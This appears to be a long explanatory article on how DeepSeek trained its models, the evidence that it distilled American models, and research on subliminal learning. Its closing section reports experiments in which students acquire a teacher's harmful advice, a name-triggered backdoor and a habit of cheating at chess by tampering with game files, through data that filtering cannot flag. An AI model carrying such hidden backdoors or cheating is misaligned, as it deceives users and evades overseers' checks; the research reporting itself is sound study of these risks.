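Training agents also takes many tasks, and DeepSeek used about 85,000. Models helped create many of them, and the checks on those tasks differed greatly.

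The best-grounded tasks were the coding ones, which DeepSeek built from bug reports and their human-written fixes on the website GitHub. An agent based on V3.2 set up the software for each task, and DeepSeek kept the task only if the human fix made at least one failing test pass without breaking any others.

The 50,275 search tasks relied much more on models. One agent researched an obscure subject on the web and wrote a question with an answer. Several other agents tried to answer the question, and a verification agent with access to search checked all the answers. DeepSeek kept a question only if the verification agent found that the original answer was right and all the others were wrong.

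This selects hard questions, but it can also select faulty ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong reference answer, and the answering agents all fail on a fifth of the good ones. They will also disagree with nearly all of the 50 wrong answers, because they are unlikely to make the same mistakes. That leaves 190 good questions and about 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. The verification agent, which is also a model, has to catch the faulty questions.

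An agent created nearly everything for 4,417 general tasks. In DeepSeek's example, a traveller wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, lunch and dinner that day must cost less than 350 yuan in total. Finding such a plan is difficult, but a short program can easily check one.

The agent wrote the task, a program that solves it and another program that checks the solution. If the solution failed the check, the agent changed one of the two programs until the solution passed. Passing shows that the programs agree, but not that either follows the task's instructions. For example, if a task set a restaurant budget and the agent left it out of both programs, a plan that exceeded the budget would still get full marks.

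DeepSeek removed tasks that V3.2 never solved in 100 attempts. It also tried 50 of the general tasks on other companies' models, and the best of them, GPT-5, solved 62% on the first attempt. These results show that many of the tasks are solvable, though a faulty checker could accept a wrong solution from any model.

The best evidence that the tasks were useful comes from tests that DeepSeek didn't generate. Reinforcement learning on the general tasks alone substantially improved an early version of V3.2 on three outside tests of tool use. A model trained only on search and code tasks showed no such improvement.

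### V4: learning from specialists' probabilities

V3.2 learned from text that the specialists wrote. With V4, DeepSeek went further and used the specialists' probabilities. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it reports that on-policy distillation "entirely replaced" the final round of mixed reinforcement learning. DeepSeek still trained each specialist with fine-tuning and GRPO. The final model then wrote its own answers, and more than ten specialists served as its teachers. The loss is

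loss = Σ w(i) × reverse KL(student, specialist i)

where w(i) is the weight that DeepSeek gives to each specialist. The aim is for the student to learn from whichever one is relevant, such as the mathematics specialist on a mathematics problem.

Versions of on-policy distillation that use less computation score only the word the student writes. DeepSeek instead compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for the entire vocabulary. In the earlier example, the teacher gave "tea" 60%, "coffee" 38% and "gravel" 2%, while the student gave each of them a third. Scoring a single word gives a penalty of −0.59 if the student writes "tea", −0.13 for "coffee" and +2.81 for "gravel". The average is 0.70, but any one score can be far from it. Using all three probabilities gives 0.70 every time. DeepSeek found that this made training more stable, though doing it with so many large teachers took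 extra engineering.

DeepSeek says this method largely avoids the loss of ability that often comes with mixed reinforcement learning. But in experiments by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, the student models did worse than the best teachers on tasks that combined several skills, which gives some reason for caution.

The change also affects which model's answers are checked. With V3.2, DeepSeek used answer keys and tests to score the final model's own answers until the end of training. With V4, it scores only the specialists' answers this way, and the final model learns to match the specialists, including any bad habits that the scoring missed.

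For tasks without a clear answer, DeepSeek also stopped training a separate scorer on large numbers of human judgements. Instead, the model in training grades its own answers against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its grading. DeepSeek describes the scoring as highly robust and says it needed only a small, varied set of human annotations. These few annotations are an outside check, but any blind spot in the model can affect both its answers and the grades it gives them.

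### What did the training cost?

DeepSeek calculated its widely quoted costs by multiplying GPU hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour for an Nvidia H800 chip.

| Work | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
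| R1: training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating fine-tuning examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The GPU hours are consistent with the other details DeepSeek gives. It trained R1-Zero on 512 chips for about 198 hours, or just over 101,000 GPU hours. V3 needed 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, for a total of 2,664,000 GPU hours.

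An outside estimate also supports the figure for V3. The general formulas for training cost in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predict about 2.5 million GPU hours for a model of V3's size. The predicted cost is only $2.9 million because the estimate uses a much lower price per hour, so the hours are more informative than the dollar figure.

The estimate covers only the cost of one successful training run, not the full cost of developing the model. DeepSeek states that the V3 total excludes earlier research and trial experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The R1 total excludes the cost of V3, which R1 was built on. Together, the two totals come to about $5.9 million. The R1 total also excludes DeepSeek's earlier trials of its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model, which used a different type of chip.

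Both totals cover only computing time, so they leave out salaries, human annotators and data collection. They also seem to leave out the training of some teacher models. DeepSeek counted 5,000 GPU hours for V3's post-training, but R1-Zero alone later took 101,000, so the V3 figure is unlikely to include training the internal R1 model that helped produce V3's reasoning examples.

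## Did DeepSeek also train on the output of American models?

DeepSeek probably trained some of its later models on the output of American models. The evidence is weaker for V3 and R1, the models that made DeepSeek famous. DeepSeek has never published a full record of its training data, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence. An American company can often tell who sends requests to its model, but it can't see what happens to the answers afterwards, so claims about DeepSeek's access to American models are more reliable than claims that it trained on their output. It is hardest to establish how much any such training improved DeepSeek's models.

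Nearly everyone in this dispute has something to gain from it. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with DeepSeek, the American government wants to stay ahead of China in AI, and DeepSeek has a reputation for doing a lot with little money.

### V3 calls itself ChatGPT

DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024. Within days, users noticed that its answers sometimes identified it as ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant. Lucas Beyer, an AI researcher who was moving from Google to OpenAI, reported that this happened in five of eight answers.

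V3 may have called itself ChatGPT because DeepSeek trained it on ChatGPT's answers, or because it learned the name from the web, where people had been posting ChatGPT conversations for two years. By 2024, a base model's most likely completion of "I am an AI assistant called" was probably "ChatGPT". A developer has to train a model to give its own name, and DeepSeek may not have done this thoroughly. Google's Gemini made a similar mistake in 2023, when it sometimes answered in Chinese that it was a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Since V3 would give the same wrong name in either case, the mistake is weak evidence that DeepSeek trained it on ChatGPT's answers.

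### The first accusations

R1 came out on January 20, 2025, and American technology shares fell sharply a week later. OpenAI then told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, was more definite, saying there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had "distilled the knowledge out of OpenAI's models" (WYSU, 2026).

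OpenAI keeps records of accounts and requests, so it was in a good position to know who had used its models, but it could not observe DeepSeek's training. Neither OpenAI nor Sacks published the evidence, so nobody else could check how many requests DeepSeek made, when it made them or what they were about.

In April 2025, the House Select Committee on China reported that DeepSeek appeared to have used stolen American technology. OpenAI had given the committee information about DeepSeek's use of its models, so the committee's finding was not a fully independent confirmation.

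The timing makes these accusations possible. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-4o in May 2024 and an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, so DeepSeek could have trained V3 or R1 on answers from any of them. However, OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, which made that reasoning much harder to copy than an ordinary answer.

### Signs of Gemini's style

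DeepSeek released an updated R1 on May 28, 2025. Sam Paech, an Australian developer who compares the words and phrases that models overuse, found that the new version's wording was closer to that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Paech suggested that DeepSeek had switched from OpenAI's models to Gemini as a source of synthetic data.

Paech had no obvious stake in the dispute but could see only the models' outputs. Similar wording doesn't prove that one model was trained on another's output, since two developers can end up with models that write alike by rewarding similar answers.

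Even so, this is better evidence than V3's confusion about its name, because text from the web is a less likely explanation. DeepSeek said it built the May update on the V3 base model from December 2024, whose pre-training ended before Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. If the new style did come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the update must have acquired it in post-training, where developers choose their data much more deliberately.

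### What DeepSeek has said

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper along with the referees' questions. According to Gibney's report in *Nature*, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that the base model had trained on the web and would have taken in any AI-written text there.

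Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores developers on how much they disclose, reproduces a more detailed statement from DeepSeek. The company says it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. It concedes that some pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the model may have learned indirectly. It denies deliberately adding OpenAI's output during the cooldown, the last phase of pre-training, when developers often switch to their best data.

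Indirect learning of this kind could involve a lot of text. If OpenAI's models generated one in a thousand of V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens, V3 would have trained on 14.8 billion tokens of their output, more than three times the size of R1's fine-tuning set. The real share is unknown. Every developer that trains on recent web pages, including American developers, has the same problem.

DeepSeek's denials are also fairly narrow. Its denial about pre-training covers only deliberate use of OpenAI's output, and its denial to the referees covers only reasoning examples for R1. Neither mentions Claude or Gemini, and neither can apply to models that DeepSeek made later.

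Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek no credit for explaining how it acquired its data, partly because the company had not fully described the data it used to develop R1 from V3. CRFM gave it credit for naming sources of synthetic data. But in CRFM's sample of a good answer, the developer states that it used "only" certain models, and the passage CRFM quotes from DeepSeek doesn't rule out other models.

### The counts of February 2026

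The accusations became more specific in February 2026, when OpenAI wrote to the same House committee that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access U.S. AI models", as Just Security reports. This claim still concerns access to the models rather than training on their output.

That month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first public count, attributing more than 150,000 exchanges (each one request and one reply) with its model Claude to DeepSeek. Anthropic based this on network addresses, payment patterns and data attached to the requests, and said it had traced accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so any such use broke its rules whatever the purpose.

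Some of the requests asked Claude for reasoning on many kinds of tasks. Others had it grade answers against written criteria, which would make it a grader for reinforcement learning. A third group asked for inoffensive ways to answer questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted these answers to train its own models to avoid censored subjects.

All of this is consistent with training, and much of it is hard to explain as ordinary use. But a developer might have a rival's model grade answers only to compare its own models. Anthropic did not say when the exchanges took place or which DeepSeek model they helped to train.

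DeepSeek's share was also small, at about 1% of the more than 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax and over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI.

Anthropic has a political interest as well as a commercial one. It supports American limits on chip sales to China, and critics point to DeepSeek's success as a sign that the limits don't work. Anthropic argues that this success depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that taking them on a large scale also requires advanced chips. These interests don't make Anthropic's count wrong, but outsiders can't check it without the company's records.

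### The American government's advisory

On September 8, 2026, the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory (AA26-251A) on distillation by Chinese companies. The title in the NSA's announcement refers to "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns" against American companies. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.

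SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies describe an organized campaign that contributed to the training of DeepSeek's R1 and V3. The agencies also list the American models that DeepSeek targeted, most of which did not exist when DeepSeek first released V3 and R1.

| American model on the list | Release | Earliest DeepSeek model it could realistically have helped train |
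|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 variants | From March 2023 | V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025) |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | Update of V3 (March 2025) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March and April 2025 | Update of R1 (May 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | July and August 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) or V3.2 (December 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

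Only the GPT-4 variants on the list are old enough to have influenced the first versions of V3 and R1, the models that shook the stock market in January 2025. Claude 3.7 and GPT-5 came out later. The claim may still be true of the later updates to V3 and R1, which kept the same names. The Gemini previews on the list also fit Paech's observation about the May update.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's best-known figure, the $5.6 million cost of training V3, misleading because it leaves out "the true cost of the data acquired through extensive malicious distillation". The figure does leave out the cost of data, since it covers only computing time.

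Yet buying the answers would have been cheap. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $10 for a million tokens of GPT-4o output. At that price, 4.3 billion tokens, the size of R1's set of fine-tuning examples, would have cost about $43,000, less than 1% of $5.6 million. The agencies' point makes more sense if "true cost" means what the American companies spent developing their models, but developers don't normally count the full cost of developing a teacher model as part of the cost of training a student.

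The advisory matters because intelligence agencies may have sources that companies don't. However, some of its content closely matches what Anthropic had already published, such as the detail that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The agencies may have confirmed such details separately or only repeated them, so the advisory adds less support to the companies' claims than three independent accusations would.

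The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying that the government ordered them. SecureWorld points out that they present this as an inference, without direct evidence. Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* notes that the advisory came out shortly before American and Chinese officials were due to discuss AI security.

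Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The embassy's denial didn't address particular models or dates. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

### Twelve million exchanges in two weeks

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published the same month, Anthropic attributed more than 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July 2026. That is about 80 times the February figure.

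The two figures don't measure quite the same thing. According to Anthropic, when people used DeepSeek's models through coding tools, DeepSeek sent some of their requests to Claude Opus and returned Claude's answers without telling them. In one case, an employee of a Chinese technology company thought DeepSeek was analyzing internal documents, but the documents went to Claude. Some of the 12.1 million exchanges therefore served customers, whether or not DeepSeek also saved them for training.

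Anthropic says that DeepSeek saved such exchanges and trained on them, and that it also collected Claude's reasoning. These are the most direct public claims that DeepSeek used Claude's output for training. But Anthropic doesn't say how many of the exchanges DeepSeek used or which model it trained on them. It also says that several Chinese companies sent requests through the same resellers, which makes it harder to tell which company was behind each exchange.

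If the claim about customers is correct, anyone who tested DeepSeek through one of these tools that summer may have credited it with some answers that came from Claude.

### The report on GPT-6 Astra

The most recent accusation concerns OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On October 28, 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* described Chinese developers as a growing group of customers for the model. According to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026), people with direct knowledge of the matter said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on Astra's outputs to train their latest models. The DeepSeek model was V4.1-Flash 1017, an upgrade released on October 17.

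Unlike most of the other evidence, this report is about training itself. If the sources worked at DeepSeek, they could have seen things that OpenAI could not. But readers don't know who they were, where they worked or what they wanted. According to RYT9, a Thai news site, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot had not commented by the next day.

The timing is tight but possible. OpenAI released Astra in early September, about six weeks before V4.1-Flash 1017. That is enough time to collect Astra's answers and fine-tune an existing model on them, though far too little to pre-train and finish a large new one. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took only about eight days.

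### How large are these numbers?

The counts of exchanges are easier to judge next to the amounts of data in DeepSeek's own reports.

| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Agent tasks used to train V3.2 | about 85,000 |
| Exchanges with Claude, reported in February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Fine-tuning examples for R1 | 804,745 |
| Fine-tuning examples for V3 | 1.5 million |
| Answers R1-Zero wrote during reinforcement learning | about 5.3 million |
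| Exchanges with Claude over 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million |

The first 150,000 exchanges could not have replaced DeepSeek's own post-training. If DeepSeek had turned them all into training examples, they would have made up less than a fifth of a set the size of R1's. If it had used them all as grades for reinforcement learning, they would have covered less than 3% of the answers in a run like R1-Zero's.

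It could still have been useful, because a small set of good examples can change a model a great deal. DeepSeek needed only a few thousand readable examples to start R1's training. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built a training set for a large Qwen model from about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1.

The July figure works out at about 864,000 exchanges a day, more than R1's entire fine-tuning set. But a single training example may take many exchanges, particularly in programming, where an agent may send a new request after every command. In the run that Rank and colleagues published, Claude took 104 turns to finish one task. If a typical task took 100 exchanges, 12.1 million exchanges would amount to 121,000 tasks, still more than DeepSeek used for V3.2.

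Even the July traffic is tiny compared with pre-training. If each exchange contained as much text as an average R1 example, about 5,300 tokens, the total would be roughly 64 billion tokens, and V3's pre-training used about 230 times as much. Output from American models on this scale could teach a model to reason, write code or use tools in a certain way, but it could not supply most of its knowledge of the world.

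### How much of DeepSeek's progress does this explain?

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of how the six companies develop their models. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). But two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

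In a review carried by AsiaOne, Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. It found that training on American models' output had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food-delivery company, had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents. These records make it more believable that DeepSeek also trained on American models' output, but we can't tell from them how much it gained.

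There is good evidence that American output was not essential to the first R1. In DeepSeek's tests, GPT-4o scored 9.3% on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam, while R1-Zero scored 77.9%. A model trained on another model's answers sometimes does slightly better than the original, but copying GPT-4o's answers could hardly produce a gap that large. Among OpenAI's models at the time, only the o1 series was good enough at mathematics to be a plausible source, and OpenAI hid its full reasoning.

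DeepSeek also tested its reinforcement learning method on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, before OpenAI released o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's assistant version. Qwen2-Math-7B's pre-training data could not have included text written by o1, though it could have included text by older OpenAI models.

Other researchers then got similar results without DeepSeek's help. In *DAPO* (2025), a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with a modified version of DeepSeek's GRPO. The model reached 50% on the 2024 AIME in half as many training steps as DeepSeek's experiment on a Qwen model of the same size, which reached 47%. The team published its code and data.

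Lewis Tunstall, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the R1 paper, told *Nature* that no one could be completely sure R1 had not used examples from OpenAI. But he thought the replications made it likely that DeepSeek's method worked well enough without them.

These replications show that the method works, but they don't rule out that DeepSeek also used other methods or data. They also started from Qwen base models, whose full training data Alibaba has not published. If those base models had already learned a good deal from American models, reinforcement learning may have brought out skills that partly came from the American models. Neither limitation gives much support to the idea that DeepSeek simply copied R1 from American models, since the large rise in scores came during reinforcement learning with answer keys.

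The case for a large American contribution is stronger for DeepSeek's later models. DeepSeek was training these to write software and use tools as agents, which are among the skills Anthropic says Chinese developers were after. Good examples of this work are expensive to make, and the reported traffic was far larger than for the earlier models. In Anthropic's own research, distillation significantly improved these skills with fewer exchanges than the companies had collected. Anthropic gives no figures for that research, so it is better evidence that DeepSeek could have gained a lot than that it did.

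A direct test would be to train the same DeepSeek model twice, once with the output of American models and once without it. DeepSeek ran a similar comparison to measure how training on R1's reasoning affected V2.5. Only DeepSeek could run the test with American output, and it has little reason to.

My conclusion would be different for each period, so a single answer for "DeepSeek" is misleading.

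Output from the GPT-4 models may have contributed a little to the training of V3 and the first R1, mostly through web data. Claude and Astra may have supplied a substantial part of the post-training data for DeepSeek's 2026 models.

### Why distillation is not in itself illegal

No general law forbids distillation, and Anthropic calls it a legitimate method that leading companies routinely use on their own models.

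OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from using their models' output to build competing models. A customer who violates this restriction breaks a contract, which is not usually a crime. Copyright gives the companies little help, because American copyright law protects human authors, and the US Copyright Office does not register text that a machine wrote on its own.

The way a company gets access can still be illegal. Anthropic defines illicit distillation as a covert, large-scale campaign to copy a model's abilities without permission, and says that such campaigns usually depend on fraud, including stolen payment cards and login details. Using a stolen card is a crime regardless of what the buyer wants. American officials have also argued that some of this activity could count as theft of intellectual property.

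### What the White House did

Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office, wrote to the heads of federal agencies on April 23, 2026. In the memorandum, he accused groups based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Kratsios promised to share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate and work with them on defenses, according to Security Management. The administration would also explore ways to hold foreign groups accountable. The memorandum did not make distillation illegal or punish any company. Writers for Lawfare (2026) were "underwhelmed" and compared these steps to the ineffective ones the United States took during 20 years of Chinese intellectual-property theft.

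PC Gamer reports that the Chinese embassy called the claims "pure slander". The State Department then sent American diplomats a cable accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax by name, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the dispute has let the United States turn its domestic policy agenda into diplomatic action.

At meetings between the two governments in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to AsiaOne. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitments. Chinese government documents encourage companies to use distillation but don't tell them to distill American models.

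### How defenders of open models answer

Supporters of open-weight models reply that American and Chinese developers borrow from each other. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes how prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models. DeepSeek also published R1's weights under a license that lets anyone distill the model, and described its methods in enough detail for others to reproduce them.

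Another common reply is that American companies trained their own models on other people's writing without asking, so critics find it odd that these companies now object when someone else trains on their models' output. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated copies of their books.

Kratsios wrote in the memorandum that "there is nothing open about supposedly open models" that come from malicious exploitation, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

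The defenders' arguments answer the charge of hypocrisy better than the charge of breaking the rules. DeepSeek allows American companies to build on R1, but it did not have Anthropic's permission to use Claude. Still, a breach of Anthropic's terms doesn't make the resulting model less useful to the people who download it, and other researchers have still learned from DeepSeek's work.

Some Chinese researchers have a more practical objection to distillation. The Shanghai Jiao Tong team that trained a Qwen model on o1's answers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for someone else's next breakthrough.

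## Can a model pass on traits that nobody can see in the training data?

At least in experiments, a student model can pick up its teacher's liking for owls, or its tendency to give harmful advice, by training on lists of numbers that contain no reference to either. The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same weights, as many of DeepSeek's teachers and students do, and is usually much weaker between unrelated models. A company can also deliberately alter its model's answers to make them less useful for training other models, and a reader may not notice those changes either.

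### Owls and numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published their work in 2026. To create a "teacher" model, they used a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request) to tell GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. They then asked the teacher to continue short lists of random numbers.

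A program discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format, so none of the remaining replies contained the word "owl". The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these replies, without the prompt about owls. When they asked this student for its favorite animal in many different ways, it chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training.

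The researchers also trained control students on numbers from a teacher without the owl prompt. Those students showed no rise in preference for owls, which rules out the possibility that training on any list of numbers would have the same effect. The effect also appeared with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers.

Reading the data more carefully doesn't seem to help much. Cloud and colleagues asked language models to find the trait in the data, but the models couldn't do it reliably. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a simple statistical classifier to separate a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. Given one list of each kind, it would pick out the panda list about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for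 guessing.

### Harmful traits

A fondness for owls is harmless, so Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with a teacher that gave harmful answers. They created this teacher by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code, a process that can also make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. This time they also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911, from the training data.

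The student gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to open-ended questions nearly 10% of the time. The original model never did, and control students did so less than 1% of the time. One control student learned from a teacher trained on secure code, so training on numbers from a teacher trained on code was not enough to cause the change. *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026) takes its headline from one reply to a user who was fed up with their husband.

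In another version, closer to real distillation, the harmful teacher wrote reasoning traces for grade-school arithmetic problems, and the researchers removed traces with wrong answers or any sign of bad intent. The student still became more likely to give harmful answers. DeepSeek used a similar filter for R1, keeping only reasoning that led to correct answers. Checking that answers are correct may reveal very little about what else the student will learn.

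### How far the effect extends

Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the animal result on open-weight models and then tested preferences for politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored Donald Trump, a Qwen student mentioned him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Ministral 8B, a model from the French company Mistral, showed almost no effect for any trait. A few Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favorite animal.

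More complicated traits can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. This is a simple backdoor, a behavior that appears only in response to a trigger. The teacher's number lists contained no names or French, but students trained on them answered in French 23.5% of the time when the prompt contained a woman's name, and never when it contained a man's name or no name.

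In another of their experiments, the teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game's files. After training on its numbers, its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control students. For both of these results, the students trained on the teacher's probabilities for each number as well as the numbers themselves. When a student trained on only the numbers, passing on the French backdoor took 50 times as many examples, and the effect was still weaker.

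Students can gain useful skills in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters in a string of words, then trained students on its answers to ordinary requests unrelated to spelling. The best students' counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. The teacher's accuracy was 95.2%, and students fell short of their teachers in all of these experiments.

The effect isn't very reliable, though. Even with the stronger version of the method in *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the same trait could transfer strongly in one training run and not at all in the next. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which covers models that also handle images, a preference rose by only 3 to 10 percentage points in one series of tests. Most results for preferences about faces were too small to distinguish from zero.

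### When teacher and student have different base models

Cloud and colleagues also trained students on numbers from a different model. The preference generally did not transfer; for example, a Qwen student did not pick it up from GPT-4.1 nano's numbers. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which could pass preferences to each other. An OpenAI employee had said publicly that the two models started from the same weights.

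Dubiński and colleagues got the same result with letter counting. They trained a model from Nvidia's Nemotron family on unrelated answers from the Qwen teacher, and its letter-counting accuracy was 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. The Nemotron model was able to learn the skill, since training it directly on letter counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

### Why shared starting weights matter

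Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same weights. The teacher takes one very small training step toward some goal, such as liking owls. The student then takes one small step to imitate the teacher's output on any inputs. According to the theorem, the student's step never points away from the teacher's step. Unless the two steps are at right angles, the student also gets better at the teacher's goal.

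The proof is short if the student minimizes the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. Let u be the direction in which the teacher's weights move, and ε the small size of the move. Let J be the table of numbers that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. Then

difference between the teacher's and student's outputs ≈ ε J u

student's step = α ε Jᵀ J u

where α is the student's learning rate, which sets the size of its steps, and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether the two steps point the same way, multiply them together:

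u · (student's step) = α ε |J u|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher. The teacher moved in the direction that reduced its loss fastest, so any movement along u also reduces the student's loss on the teacher's goal.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how this works. It gives an input (x, y) the score a × x + b × y. Its score for the input (1, 1) represents how much it likes owls, and both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to like owls raises both weights to 0.1, so its owl score becomes 0.2.

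The student is trained only on the teacher's score for an input unrelated to the owl question, (3, −1). The teacher's score for this input is 3 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.2, and the student's is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step toward the teacher's answer changes the student's weights by +0.06 and −0.02. The student's owl score is now 0.04, which is a slight preference for owls.

If the student instead starts with weights of 0.2 and −0.1, its owl score is 0.1 and its score for the unrelated input is 0.7. Training it towards the teacher's 0.2 on the unrelated input changes its weights by −0.15 and +0.05. Its owl score then falls to 0, further from the teacher's than before, because most of the gap between the two models came from their different starting points.

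Cloud and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They gave the teacher three extra outputs that didn't correspond to any digit, and trained a student to copy only those three outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognized more than half of the digits in a test, although it had never trained on a digit or a label. This worked only when the student and teacher started with the same weights.

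The theorem covers much less than a real training run. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theorem assumes a single step and doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that as a teacher moves further from the shared start, the student at first gets a clearer signal but may eventually recover a smaller share of the change. The theorem also doesn't determine the size of the effect. In the toy example, the student's owl score rose by a fifth of the teacher's, but a different unrelated input could have made the rise almost zero.

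### What carries the trait?

The theorem doesn't identify what in the numbers carries a preference for owls. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed answer for simple preferences. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of internal numbers called activations. Researchers can change the model's behavior by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to these activations.

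Blank and colleagues found that a prompt such as "You love cats" works much like adding a steering vector. The vector makes the model talk about cats, but it also slightly changes everything else the model writes, including its choice of random numbers. A student with the same weights can reproduce those small changes by learning a similar vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. When the researchers undid the student's change along this direction, more than half of its new preference disappeared.

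This also helps predict which traits will transfer. Adding the vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs directly to Qwen didn't change its favorite animal, and students didn't learn those preferences from numbers either. Another company's model represents cats differently, so the same small changes in the numbers don't make it prefer cats.

A single vector probably isn't the whole explanation. Dubiński and colleagues tuned one directly for letter counting, and it raised accuracy only to 48.8%, compared with 59.8% for their best students. It also failed completely when the correct count was higher than any in its training examples, while those students got 11.1% right.

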